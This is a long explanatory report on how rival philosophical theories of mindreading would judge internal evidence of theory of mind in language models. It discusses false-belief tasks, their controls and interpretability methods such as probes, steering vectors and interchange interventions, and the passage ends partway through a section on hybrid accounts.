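# What Internal Evidence Would Show Theory of Mind in a Language Model, According to Rival Theories of Mindreading

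## False-belief tasks and how researchers look inside language models

Theory of mind, also called mindreading, is the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or knows. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested it with false-belief tasks. Each task is a short story in which a character is unaware of a change, followed by a question about what that character thinks or will do. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many of these questions correctly. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to theory of mind, partly because they have never agreed on how people work out what others think.

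There are three relevant accounts of how people understand other minds. According to theory-theory, people apply a body of knowledge about how mental states arise and cause behaviour. According to simulation theory, they run their own thinking on pretend inputs and assign the result to the other person. According to minimal accounts, some belief tracking needs no concept of belief, only simpler states that work within predictable limits. All three concern the process behind an answer, so a correct answer to a false-belief question cannot by itself settle whether a model has theory of mind. What would have to happen inside the model for it to count as theory of mind under each account? Possibly none of the accounts fits. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, consider it unclear whether the leading accounts of human mindreading help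 to describe language models at all.

### The task and its control

This report uses one story as its example throughout. Anna sees the keys in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, Ben moves them to a bag. Researchers then ask the model where Anna thinks the keys are, where she will look for them, or where they actually are.

The false-belief task goes back to Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who told children about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is out. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where Maxi would look, while 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did.

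A correct answer to the false-belief story is weak evidence by itself. A model would also answer "drawer" if it always named the first place mentioned or had lost track of the move. The question about where the keys really are tests whether the model kept track of the move. To test whether it always names the first place, researchers add a true-belief control, which is the same story except that Anna watches Ben move the keys.

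| Question | Anna is away during the move | Anna watches the move |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Anna think the keys are? | drawer | bag |
| Where will Anna look for them? | drawer | bag |
| Where are the keys? | bag | bag |

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) 12 scenarios, each in 16 versions. They varied whether the character saw the move, the order in which the story mentioned the two places, and the wording of the final sentence. In the keys story, some versions would end "Anna thinks the keys are in the" and others "Anna goes to get the keys from the". They took the model's answer to be whichever location it gave the higher probability.

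Larger models did better on the false-belief stories and worse on the controls. At the end of its main training phase, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open-source model, answered 94% of false-belief stories and 19% of true-belief stories correctly with the "thinks" wording. With "goes to get", the figures were 54% and 90%. With "thinks", the model mostly named the old location whether or not the character had seen the move, so a test using only false-belief stories would have wrongly suggested near-perfect mindreading. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the verb is partly responsible. People tend to say "Anna thinks" when they doubt that Anna is right, so a model trained on their text may learn to follow "thinks" with something false. Adults also find the true-belief versions somewhat harder, but by a much smaller margin.

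The example has separate questions about what Anna thinks and where she will look because models can pass one and fail the other. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recognised characters' mental states in 99.4% of cases on one benchmark but predicted the resulting behaviour in only 28.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When they added a reminder of the mental state to the prompt, accuracy on behaviour rose to 63.2%, so the model had failed partly because it did not use information it could already produce. Researchers looking inside a model therefore have reason to test both questions, since a state that affects only the answer to "what does she think?" does much less than a belief does in a person.

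### Same answers or the same computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe an ambiguity behind much of the disagreement about whether models "have" theory of mind. People observe an action and infer a mental state that would explain it. Asking whether a model has theory of mind can mean asking whether it infers the same mental state from the same observation, or whether it does so by the same computation.

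They use multiplication as a comparison. A program that looks up every product in a stored table gives the same answers as someone who multiplies, and each time it fails, an engineer can add the missing entry, which improves its score without changing its method. They also imagine a robot built to pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its own forehead. The engineer programs the robot to raise its arm whenever a red dot appears in view. The robot passes, but we learn nothing from this about self-recognition in the robot or in children.

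Hu and colleagues point out that "the model has theory of mind" can express three claims of increasing strength: that the model matches people's answers, that it matches their computation, or that it matches their computation and this computation is theory-like. A theory-like computation uses a general model of how mental states produce actions to work backwards from actions to mental states. They list two rival proposals about what people do, which are simulation and a direct mapping from visible features to mental states. They think evaluation should target the computation, but nobody can check a model against "the human computation" without first choosing one of these three accounts, and a result that satisfies one theory may be irrelevant to another.

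### What current models can do

Language models have done well on behavioural tests for some time. In 2024 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-olds. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for the study so that models could not have memorised them.

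The best-known reply came from Tomer Ullman, who changed the tasks slightly so that the character no longer has a false belief. In one standard task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam would believe it held chocolate. This looks like a learned response to a familiar kind of story, but Hu and colleagues give two reasons for caution. They note that people also do worse on the altered versions, although models' performance drops more, and that a model might fail because it does not connect transparency with seeing, which is a gap in its knowledge of physics.

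Newer models have closed much of this gap on simple questions. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was almost perfect on a false-belief task. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used harder stories, with many interleaved events, and checked them for shortcuts. On questions about a single character's belief, GPT-6 Sol scored 92% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.5% when answering immediately. With step-by-step reasoning, they scored 94% and 93% on the half of the stories written as prose. Accuracy fell steeply as beliefs were nested more deeply. On questions such as "where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", four leading models averaged 20% when answering directly and 60.5% with extended reasoning. People answered 33% of questions correctly across all levels of nesting,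 though they could not reread the stories.

Models also do well when they have to act on what they infer. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had GPT-5 play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned about their opponent to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to match each program's and outperformed the human players. The researchers caution that identical choices may come from different processes.

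The tests remain a weak point because models can use shortcuts to answer them. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, showed that spurious patterns alone can yield up to 99% accuracy on tasks used to train theory of mind into models. They also showed that belief questions are especially vulnerable because many can be answered by tracking where things are. Models can also use general knowledge as a shortcut. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom; a model could answer "kitchen" because that is where forks usually are.

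Careful experimenters can block most of these routes. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, randomised the order of the clauses and put two candidate answers in each of their harder items, so that a model could not succeed by repeating the only candidate. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% on questions about one character's view of another's belief when the text contained a single candidate answer, but 28% when it contained two. Good controls rule out particular shortcuts, but they do not show which of the remaining processes produced the answer. To find that out, researchers have to look at the network itself.

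### A transformer in brief

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into words or pieces of words and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text. The vector at the last position determines the model's probabilities for the next word. If the input is the keys story followed by "Anna thinks the keys are in the", a model that answers correctly ends with a vector at the final "the" that makes "drawer" more probable than "bag".

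The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A layer does not replace the vector at a position; it computes something from the vector and adds the result. If h is the vector after a given layer and F is what the next layer computes, then

h(next) = h + F(h).

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so information from an early layer can remain available to much later ones.

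A layer does most of its work separately at each position. Only its attention heads, of which there are several, move information between positions. A head at one position gives weights to the earlier positions, takes information from those with high weights, and adds it to the residual stream at its own position. The word "drawer" and the fact that Anna left can therefore affect the vector at the final "the" only through these heads, perhaps in several steps.

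Van Duijn and colleagues describe one well-understood case, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. In a story that contains the phrase "in the drawer", this head could raise the probability of "drawer" after "in the", regardless of what Anna had seen. The answer would be right, but it would not qualify as mindreading under any of the three theories.

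### Probes, steering vectors and interchange interventions

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Researchers use three main methods to study them, which support claims of different strength.

A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher would write many stories like Anna's, run the model on them, record the residual stream at the last word, and train the classifier to predict where the character thinks the object is. If the probe succeeds on stories it was not trained on, the information is present in the activations. But if Anna always misses the move, she always thinks the keys are where they were first, and the probe may have learned to predict that location instead of her belief. Van Duijn and colleagues also caution that a powerful enough classifier may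 compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, and that a model may hold information it never uses.

A **steering vector** is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Kouwenhoven and colleagues made one from the two wordings described above. They took the activations at the last word of the "thinks" version of a story, subtracted those of the "goes to get" version, and averaged the differences over eleven of their twelve scenarios. Then they added the vector to a middle layer of the model, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, while it processed the twelfth. On stories with the "goes to get" wording, adding the vector made the model more accurate when the character had a false belief and less accurate when the character had a true one.

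In the keys story, adding the direction pushes the model towards "drawer" whether or not Anna saw Ben. The direction clearly affects behaviour, which a probe alone cannot show. But it does not track what Anna believes, and a study that steered only false-belief stories could easily have presented it as a direction for belief. Adding it also lowered accuracy somewhat on false-belief stories that already said "thinks", perhaps because the extra push disrupted a model already near its ceiling.

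An **interchange intervention** replaces part of the activations on one input with the corresponding part from another, to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Suppose the model first reads a second story, in which Anna sees the keys in a cupboard and then stays to watch Ben move them to a basket. It completes this one with "basket". The researcher now runs the original story again, copies in the activations of one component from the second story, and leaves everything else alone. There are several possible results:

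- The answer changes to "basket". The component carried a place. Since the keys really are in the basket and Anna knows it, another pair of stories would have to show whether it was the place Anna believes in or the true one.
- The answer changes to "bag". No bag appears in the second story, so the component cannot have carried the word. It carried something more abstract, such as the fact that Anna saw the move, and the rest of the network applied this to the places in the original story.
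- The answer stays "drawer". Either the component plays no part here or another one does the same job and makes up for it.

This is why interchange interventions can support a claim about the role a component plays. The strength of the evidence depends on what researchers copy. For example, swapping the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always transfers the answer because that vector fully determines the output, so the result is uninformative.

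Narrower swaps are more informative. Steele and colleagues used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" and copied in a small slice of the activations from an item whose colour was red. The model's answer changed from blue to red. They found the slice with a training procedure, and they acknowledge that a slice found this way may change the answer as intended without being part of the model's own mechanism. To guard against this, they compared it with random slices and checked further predictions that a slice merely fitted to the task would be unlikely to satisfy.

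All of these methods require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their strongest systems. Most of the internal evidence therefore comes from open models with a few billion parameters, while only the developers can inspect the activations of the models that score highest on false-belief questions.

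## What theory-theory requires: an abstract concept of belief

*Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* (Premack and Woodruff, 1978) gives two reasons for calling the attribution of mental states a "theory". Beliefs and purposes can't be observed directly, so they have to be inferred. People also use these inferred states to predict behaviour, much as physicists use unobserved particles to predict what a detector will show. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* traces the name "theory-theory" to the philosopher Adam Morton in 1980.

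Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee, Sarah, videotapes of a person trying to reach bananas. They paused each tape near the end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials. She may have worked out what the person wanted, or she may have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it. Premack and Woodruff accepted that the experiment could not separate these explanations, but argued that a theory, unlike associations, also yields predictions in unfamiliar situations. Both explanations are also possible when a language model gives the right answer to a familiar kind of story.

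The developmental psychologists Gopnik and Wellman compare children with scientists, arguing that children construct intuitive theories of the world and revise them in response to evidence. These theories are coherent, abstract, causal representations that often include hidden entities. Belief would be one of these entities. A child who has the concept can use it to explain why Anna opens the wrong drawer, why a friend jumps at a surprise party and why a lie works.

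Josef Perner, who helped to devise the false-belief task, asked what kind of concept this is. As Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, explains, Perner and other empiricists took children's success from about the age of four as a sign that they had acquired a "meta-representational" concept of belief. Such a child understands a belief as a representation, which depicts the world and may depict it wrongly. (An out-of-date photograph also depicts the world wrongly, so researchers use photographs to check whether the machinery is specific to belief.)

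Alan Leslie disagrees about where the concept comes from. Leslie (2000) grants that people form theories about when beliefs turn out false, but holds that the concept of belief comes before any such theory. On this modular variant of theory-theory, the concept belongs to a specialised, innate mechanism, and children do not have to discover it as scientists discover things. *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, which Leslie co-wrote with Nichols, Stich and others, still counts a mindreading module as a theory because it would contain information about minds. A language model starts training with random weights, so it has no innate concept of belief. But both variants hold that a mature mindreader has the concept, and researchers can look for it in a trained model without settling how children get it.

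### What makes a state a belief

Theory-theorists usually define belief by its causes and effects, which together make up its functional role. Robins describes a way of doing this without circularity, called Ramsification. One gathers the ordinary statements people accept about mental states, replaces each mental term with a variable, and asserts that there are states that make the whole set true. A small fragment for Anna would read:

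There are states B and D such that
- if Anna sees the keys in a place, or someone she trusts tells her they are there, she enters B about that place;
- if she is in B about a place and in D about having the keys, she goes to that place;
- if she is in B about one place and finds the keys in another, she is surprised.

"Belief" then names whatever fills the position of B, and "desire" names whatever fills the position of D. The definition doesn't specify what these states are made of, so either a pattern of activity in a brain or a pattern of numbers in a transformer could qualify.

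Beliefs normally come from perception, inference or what people say. In an example of perception from *Folk Psychology* (Stich and Nichols, 1992), a man will probably believe that Mary has insulted him if she makes a rude gesture in front of him, but not if she makes it behind his back. The effects of a belief depend on what else is in the person's mind. *How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) points out that belief and desire help to explain behaviour only in combination with each other. Beliefs also explain surprise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that when someone does a double take at a restaurant bill, we assume that they expected it to be lower and did not want to pay so much.

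This role does not limit what a belief can be about. The same principles apply whether Anna believes that her keys are in the drawer, that a chocolate box holds chocolates or that the man at the door is a plumber.

Desire's role is easy to miss in the standard keys story because we assume Anna wants her keys. Suppose instead that she is trying to give up driving and wants to avoid them. She needs a pen, and she knows there is one in the drawer and another in the bag. If she didn't see the keys being moved from the drawer to the bag, she will go to the bag, because she thinks the keys are still in the drawer. She will be surprised to find them in the bag because she believed they were elsewhere, and annoyed because she wanted to avoid them. If she had wanted the keys, finding them there would have surprised and pleased her.

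| Where will Anna go? | She missed the move | She watched the move |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to find the keys | drawer | bag |
| She wants to avoid the keys | bag | drawer |

Changing either her belief or her desire reverses the answer, and changing both restores it. A model that always named the old location would get half of these cases right, and so would one that always named the real location.

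The same knowledge also works in reverse, from actions to mental states, which Hu and colleagues treat as part of a theory-like computation. If Anna goes to the bag, she may want the keys and think they are there, or she may want to avoid them and think they are in the drawer. Someone who knows her desire can infer her belief. Let b be her belief, d her desire and a her action. If her beliefs do not depend on her desires, Bayes' rule gives

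P(b | a, d) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b).

Suppose that Anna is equally likely beforehand to think the keys are in the drawer or in the bag, and that she acts in line with her belief and desire nine times out of ten. If she wants to avoid the keys and goes to the bag, the probability that she thinks they are in the drawer is 0.9.

### Four tests of a belief variable

If a language model has this concept, some part of its activations should fill the role of B. That part would be a belief variable, an internal state that represents what an agent believes and that the model uses to answer many different questions about that agent. Researchers can test each part of this role with interchange interventions, in which they copy the candidate variable's value from the model's run on one story into its run on another.

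The same variable should represent beliefs with different contents, such as where an object is, what a container holds and who someone is. Its value will differ between these cases, but the same part of the activations should hold it and the same later components should read it. To test this, researchers could locate the variable using stories about moved objects, then intervene on it in a story in which Anna mistakes a visitor for a plumber. Replacing its value with the one from another story, in which she mistakes him for a postman, should change the model's answer about who she thinks he is.

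Beliefs about identity are an especially demanding case. Anna may believe that Ben lives next door but not that the masked singer at the party does, because she doesn't know they are the same man. A record of which people and objects Anna has seen, and where, would not capture this difference.

A variable that represents belief should affect the model's answers to many questions. Suppose researchers copy the variable from the story in which Anna watched the move into the one in which she was away. After this single replacement, the model should answer that she thinks the keys are in the bag, that she will look there and that finding them there will not surprise her. Its answer about where the keys really are should not change. If only the answer about what she thinks changes, the replaced part may have more to do with the word "thinks" than with belief.

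Anna could learn that Ben moved the keys by watching him, by getting a call from him, or by finding the drawer empty and remembering that he usually puts keys in the bag. Whichever way she learns it, the variable should take the value "bag". Copying the variable from one of these stories into another should leave the model's answer unchanged, and copying it from any of them into the original story should change the answer from "drawer" to "bag". Researchers need both results, because replacing a part of the model that plays no role would also leave the answer unchanged.

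False testimony makes this test harder to pass by a shortcut. If Ben calls Anna and lies that he left the keys in the car, she will think they are there, though they never were. A component that only tracked the keys' earlier locations could not produce this answer.

**A separate desire.** Another variable should hold what Anna wants, and it should combine with the belief variable as in the table. In the story where she missed the move and wants the keys, the model answers "drawer". Replacing her belief with the one she has after watching the move should change the predicted action to "bag". Replacing only her desire, with one from a story in which she avoids the keys, should also change the action to "bag", but the model should still answer that she thinks the keys are in the drawer. Replacing both should change the action back to "drawer". A network that computed her destination directly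 from the story might answer every question in the table correctly, but researchers would find no way to change her desire while leaving her belief alone.

### What would count against it

A model could instead have separate rules that link each kind of evidence to each kind of answer. *Snipping or Editing?*, a paper on the chimpanzee debate, describes how advocates of mindreading argue against a similar alternative on grounds of simplicity. They say that attributing mental states explains many behaviours at once, while the alternative needs a different rule for each. With m sources of belief and n types of question, direct rules require m × n links, while a shared variable requires m + n. For three of each, that is nine links compared with six, and for ten of each, it is 100 compared with 20.

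This gives some reason to expect that training would produce a shared variable, but a model with billions of parameters also has room for a hundred rules. Theory-theory would lose support if the model used one mechanism to answer questions about thoughts and another to answer questions about actions, and changing either left the other's answers intact. It would also lose support if the variable worked in stories about moved objects but failed when the same events appeared in a dialogue, so researchers check whether probes and steering vectors also work on new tasks.

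*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o for this kind of failure. In one set of prompts, a character who liked or disliked apples and oranges chose between a nearby box and a basket across the room. The character had only beliefs about what each contained. The other set had the same logical structure, but the character chose between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. A model that applied one abstract theory should give matching answers in both. GPT-4o's predictions of the character's actions correlated at only 0.48 across the two settings. When it inferred beliefs and desires from actions, its answers about beliefs correlated at 0.78 and those about desires at 0.18. When the researchers gave it the mental states it had inferred, it also often failed to predict the original action.

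These results suggest that GPT-4o handled beliefs more abstractly than desires, but they are weak evidence about whether it had a belief variable. The model might have represented the character's belief in the same way in both settings and made its mistake later, when it weighed the belief against the effort of walking or the time spent waiting. Muchovej and colleagues also ran their tests in November 2024, and newer models have since surpassed GPT-4o.

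A partial failure would be harder to interpret. Premack and Woodruff set aside whether a chimpanzee's theory was good or complete, and children acquire theirs in stages. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children in North America and Europe usually understand that people can have different desires before they understand false beliefs, and only later understand that someone can hide an emotion. A model that passed every test except the questions about emotion might therefore have an incomplete theory. But if it used a separate mechanism for every type of question, it would have nothing that could be called a concept of belief.

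### Whether the variable must be explicit

Stich and Nichols count any internally stored body of information about a subject as a theory, whether or not it consists of sentences or rules. On their view, a neural network, which stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections, could therefore have a theory of belief even though nobody can read a list of principles from it. They also point out that linguists have never written down a complete grammar of any language, yet few people would conclude that speakers lack grammatical knowledge.

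Their definition suited a dispute with simulation theorists, but it is too broad for judging a language model. Even a set of separate rules, one for each type of question, would count as a theory. A model that failed all four tests could still have a theory in this broad sense, but it would lack the abstract concept of belief that Perner, Gopnik and Wellman attribute to children.

Heal (1994) discusses a much stricter standard, on which a person has tacit knowledge of a theory only if each proposition in the theory corresponds to a separate element inside that person. These elements must also interact causally in a way that matches the logical relations between the propositions. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies a related account by the philosopher Martin Davies to language models. Davies distinguishes tacit knowledge of a rule from storing the rule explicitly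 and from merely conforming to it. For example, an image classifier that separates cats from dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. It tacitly knows either rule only if a corresponding structure inside it causes its answers.

Davies thought that neural networks could not meet this standard. Budding argues that transformers can, and cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model then described a walk to the tower that went past the Brandenburg Gate. One change had affected related answers that the researchers had not edited individually. A belief variable should also allow this. Budding calls the evidence for tacit knowledge in language models preliminary.

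Theory-theory can therefore accept that general principles, such as the principle that people usually know about what they have watched, are spread across the weights. But if the model represents what Anna believes in a particular story, it must do so in its activations, because her belief changes between stories and the weights do not. This representation can be spread over many neurons and word positions, since researchers can still copy such a pattern, but the answers to different questions must depend on it. Failing to find such a pattern is weaker evidence than finding one, because it may exist in a form that current methods cannot isolate.

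## What simulation theory requires: reuse of the model's own reasoning

Simulation theorists doubt that mindreading needs a theory of belief. A chess player who wants to predict an opponent's next move can imagine being in the opponent's position and see which move comes to mind. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed this as a general account of mindreading in 1986, and Alvin Goldman developed it from 1989, most fully in *Simulating Minds* (2006). On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), people need not store general information about how other minds work, because they use their own minds to simulate them.

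The entry borrows a comparison from Stich and Nichols, in which someone can predict how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather either by using aerodynamic theory or by building a model of the plane and testing it. People who simulate other minds don't have to build a model, because they use their own minds. According to theory-theory, people store principles, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want. Simulation theorists think storing such a principle is wasteful, because anyone who makes decisions already has a process that works this way.

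### Pretend inputs, offline reasoning and quarantine

In Goldman's account, someone predicting where Anna will look for her keys first creates a pretend belief that the keys are in the drawer and a pretend desire to have them. They feed these inputs into their own decision-making, which runs "offline", producing a decision to go to the drawer that they don't act on. They then recognise the result as a decision, through a kind of inner perception that Goldman calls introspection, and assign it to Anna. Working out what she thinks would follow the same steps, but the inputs would be the events she knows about, and the process would be the predictor's ordinary way of keeping track of objects.

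The predictor also knows that the keys are really in the bag, and has to keep this out of the simulation. Simulation theorists call this quarantine. It can't cover everything the predictor knows. In an example of Gordon's, quoted in *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies 1994), someone imagines hearing footsteps in the basement and asks what to do now. The footsteps are pretend, but the answer also depends on real knowledge, such as that the sound would be unlikely without an intruder. A simulation of Anna likewise must leave out the move but still needs the predictor's knowledge that keys stay where people put them. When quarantine fails, the predictor attributes their own knowledge to Anna, and simulation theorists cite how often this happens as evidence for their theory.

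Gordon thinks Goldman is wrong to require that you identify a state of your own as a belief before attributing it to someone else. If you are asked whether you believe that Neptune has rings, you consider whether Neptune has rings rather than searching your mind for a belief. If you conclude that it does, you say that you believe it. Gordon calls this an ascent routine and extends it to other people. To find out where Anna thinks the keys are, you imagine being in her situation and ask where the keys are. Gordon also thinks that much everyday mindreading does not require the concept of belief.

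*Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (Gordon, 2025) goes further and proposes that by default we use one record of the facts both to plan our own actions and to interpret other people's. Treating Anna as knowing a fact then requires no operation. Treating her as ignorant of it requires one operation, disconnecting ("decoupling") the fact from the reasoning about her. Attributing a false belief to her requires two, because the simulator must also add an "as if" fact, in this case that the keys are still in the drawer. Gordon compares this with video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and stores only the differences.

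### Which reasoning is the model's own?

Under the working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simulated state must resemble the state it simulates, and the simulator must produce it by reusing the type of mechanism that produces the original. A mechanism here is a physical structure, such as part of a brain. Taken literally, the definition implies that no transformer could simulate a person, because it has no mechanism of the type that produces a person's beliefs. Researchers can still loosen the definition but keep the idea of reuse, and ask whether the model works out what Anna thinks by reusing the process through which it reaches its own conclusions.

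In people, it is fairly clear what "their own" conclusions are. In a language model, there are at least three candidates.

| The model's own process | A question it answers for itself | A question about Anna | What quarantine keeps out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts learned in training | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Anna thinks the tower is in Berlin. Which country does she think it is in? | The tower is in Paris |
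| Tracking what is true in the story | Where are the keys? | Where does Anna think the keys are? | Ben moved the keys |
| The viewpoint of the assistant character | What would you do? | What will Anna do? | The assistant's own preferences and knowledge |

Factual recall is the closest match to what we ordinarily call a model's knowledge. If the model simulates Anna's mistaken belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, it takes "Berlin" as a pretend input and reaches "Germany" with the same components it uses to recall any other city's country.

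Story tracking fits false-belief tasks better, because the training data doesn't specify where Anna's keys are. The model's record of their location can arguably count as its own belief even though the keys are fictional. The children who heard about Maxi didn't have to believe his chocolate existed, yet psychologists still treat their knowledge of where it really was as what they had to set aside.

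The assistant is the character that companies train chatbots to speak as, and it can say what "I" think or would do. Aoki and Kawahara (2025), in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs' Theory of Mind*, similarly rewrite stories about a character as stories about "you" and treat these as the model's own viewpoint. They also delete whatever the character missed, so the model doesn't have to quarantine knowledge the character lacks. If a model can attribute beliefs before developers train the assistant character into it, it must be using something other than that character.

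Simulation theorists face a similar choice about people. Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, distinguishes simulation by a person from simulation by a subsystem, such as the one that plans actions. The assistant's viewpoint is closer to the person, and recall and story tracking are closer to subsystems.

The choice of process matters because the same result can bear on one candidate and not on another. If researchers disable the components that recall facts about cities and the model still answers both questions about the keys, this is no evidence against simulation by story tracking. If they steer the assistant towards caution and the model starts predicting that Anna will act cautiously too, it may be using the assistant's preferences to predict hers, but it could still work out her beliefs in some other way. Researchers should therefore name the process before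 they run the experiment. Otherwise they could always find some process that the model uses for both its own answers and its answers about Anna, and call that simulation.

### Tests of reuse

For the keys story, the most natural version of the hypothesis is that the model reuses story tracking. Let T be the process that turns a list of events into a location, E all the events in the story, and E(Anna) the events Anna knows about. Simulation theory then implies that

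- the model's answer to "where are the keys?" is T(E) = bag;
- its answer to "where does Anna think they are?" is T(E(Anna)) = drawer.

The same components should carry out T in both cases, and only their inputs should differ. Researchers could test this by finding whatever determines which events count for Anna and replacing it with its counterpart from the story in which she watched the move. The answer about her should then change to "bag" without researchers having to alter the components that carry out T.

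A stronger test is to alter T itself. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a bag in the kitchen, watches Ben carry the bag to the car, and goes out. While she is away, Ben moves the keys from the bag to a drawer. Anna should think the keys are in the car, but the story doesn't say so, and the model has to infer that things move with their containers. Now suppose researchers alter the model so that it no longer makes this inference. When asked about a different bag that has been moved, with nobody's beliefs involved, it answers that the contents are still where the bag used to be. If the model simulates Anna, it should also answer that she thinks her keys are in the kitchen. If it has a separate principle about what people conclude when they see a bag carried away, it should still answer "car".

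Some human evidence for simulation takes this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people with Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder, who have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, although their perception and their knowledge about disgust are intact. They can still recognise disgust from visual cues other than faces. Luca Barlassina, who co-wrote the entry, concludes that simulation explains only part of the ability to recognise disgust.

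Researchers can give a language model a specific, predictable mistake and test whether it carries over from the model's own answers to those it attributes to Anna. This is a better test than removing components, which often makes a model worse at everything, so that two abilities may decline together for that reason alone. A specific mistake that carries over is much harder to explain in this way. The mistake has to be in how the model reasons, rather than in a fact it has wrong. If the edited model that Budding describes, which placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, also answered that Anna thinks the tower is there, this would not favour simulation over theory-theory, which can include the principle that people know well-known facts.

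Quarantine needs a separate test. In a transformer, attention heads at later positions can still take information from the sentence about Ben's move, so some mechanism has to stop "bag" from becoming the answer about Anna. Disabling that mechanism should make the model answer "bag" when asked what Anna thinks in the false-belief story. The model should still be right about where the keys really are, and about what Anna thinks in a version where she watched the move.

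Gordon's newer version predicts that if Anna watched everything, the model will have no separate record of her belief, only one record of where the keys are. Replacing "bag" with "cupboard" in that record should change the model's answers about both the keys and Anna's belief, even if researchers make the change late, when a theory-user would already have stored her belief separately. Suppose instead that Ben moves the keys to the bag and then back to the drawer while Anna is out. Her belief that they are in the drawer is true only by luck, and on Gordon's account a true belief held for the wrong reason needs its own "as if" fact. Replacing "drawer" with "cupboard" in the record of where the keys are should then change the answer about the keys but leave the answer about Anna at "drawer".

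Goldman's version implies an extra component that recognises the result of a simulation as a belief or a decision before the model assigns it to Anna. The model should also use this component to report its own states. Gordon's version excludes such a component.

### Why shared parts are weak evidence

If a model used some of the same components for both questions, that alone would not favour simulation. A model that applied a theory of belief would also have to read the story, remember the places in it and produce the word "drawer". It would probably use the same components for these tasks whether the question was about the keys or about Anna.

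The overlap may go further. Any plausible theory of mind includes the principle that people draw obvious conclusions from what they believe. To apply this principle to Anna, the model has to work out which conclusions are obvious, and the easiest way is to draw them itself. If it does, altering its reasoning about bags would change its answers about Anna, just as simulation theory predicts. The alteration test can therefore rule out a theory that contains its own principles about every inference people make, but not one that relies on the model's general reasoning.

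Davies suggests telling these apart by what the intermediate states represent. A simulator goes from "the keys are in the bag" to "the keys are in the car", while a theory-user goes from "Anna believes the keys are in the bag" to "Anna believes the keys are in the car". Researchers could run the model on a story with no beliefs in it, in which someone carries a bag of keys to a garage, and copy the intermediate state into the model's reasoning about Anna. If the model simulates, its answer should change to "garage". If each step is instead labelled with whose belief it is, the unlabelled state should not have this effect.

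Heal doubts that this removes the problem. Simulators who keep track of whose mind they are simulating must start with a thought about Anna's belief and end with another, so a description of the whole process will still mention beliefs at both ends. An experimenter's test therefore has to target the middle of the computation, because a label found at the final word would be compatible with either theory.

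A failure to find shared components would also be hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case of Heal's in which a mind has two decision-making mechanisms that follow the same principles, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones. Simulation theorists disagree about whether using the second would count as simulation. Currie and Ravenscroft argue for a single mechanism, partly because one is simpler than two.

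This argument is weaker for transformers. Information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones, unless the model writes a word and then reads it back. If the model tracks objects in its early layers but works out what Anna saw only in its middle layers, it cannot send the result back and run the early layers again. It would need a second copy of the tracking process in later layers, or it would have to track Anna's version of events alongside the real one from the start. A model that reasons step by step can also write out what Anna saw and then read that as a separate story. The same model might therefore reuse its tracking components when it reasons at length and rely on a copy when it answers immediately.

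### Hybrid accounts

Many researchers now think that people use both theory and simulation. If you know that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, you can conclude that he is happy without imagining anything. But finding a dollar would not please him in some situations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may notice these exceptions by putting themselves in his place.

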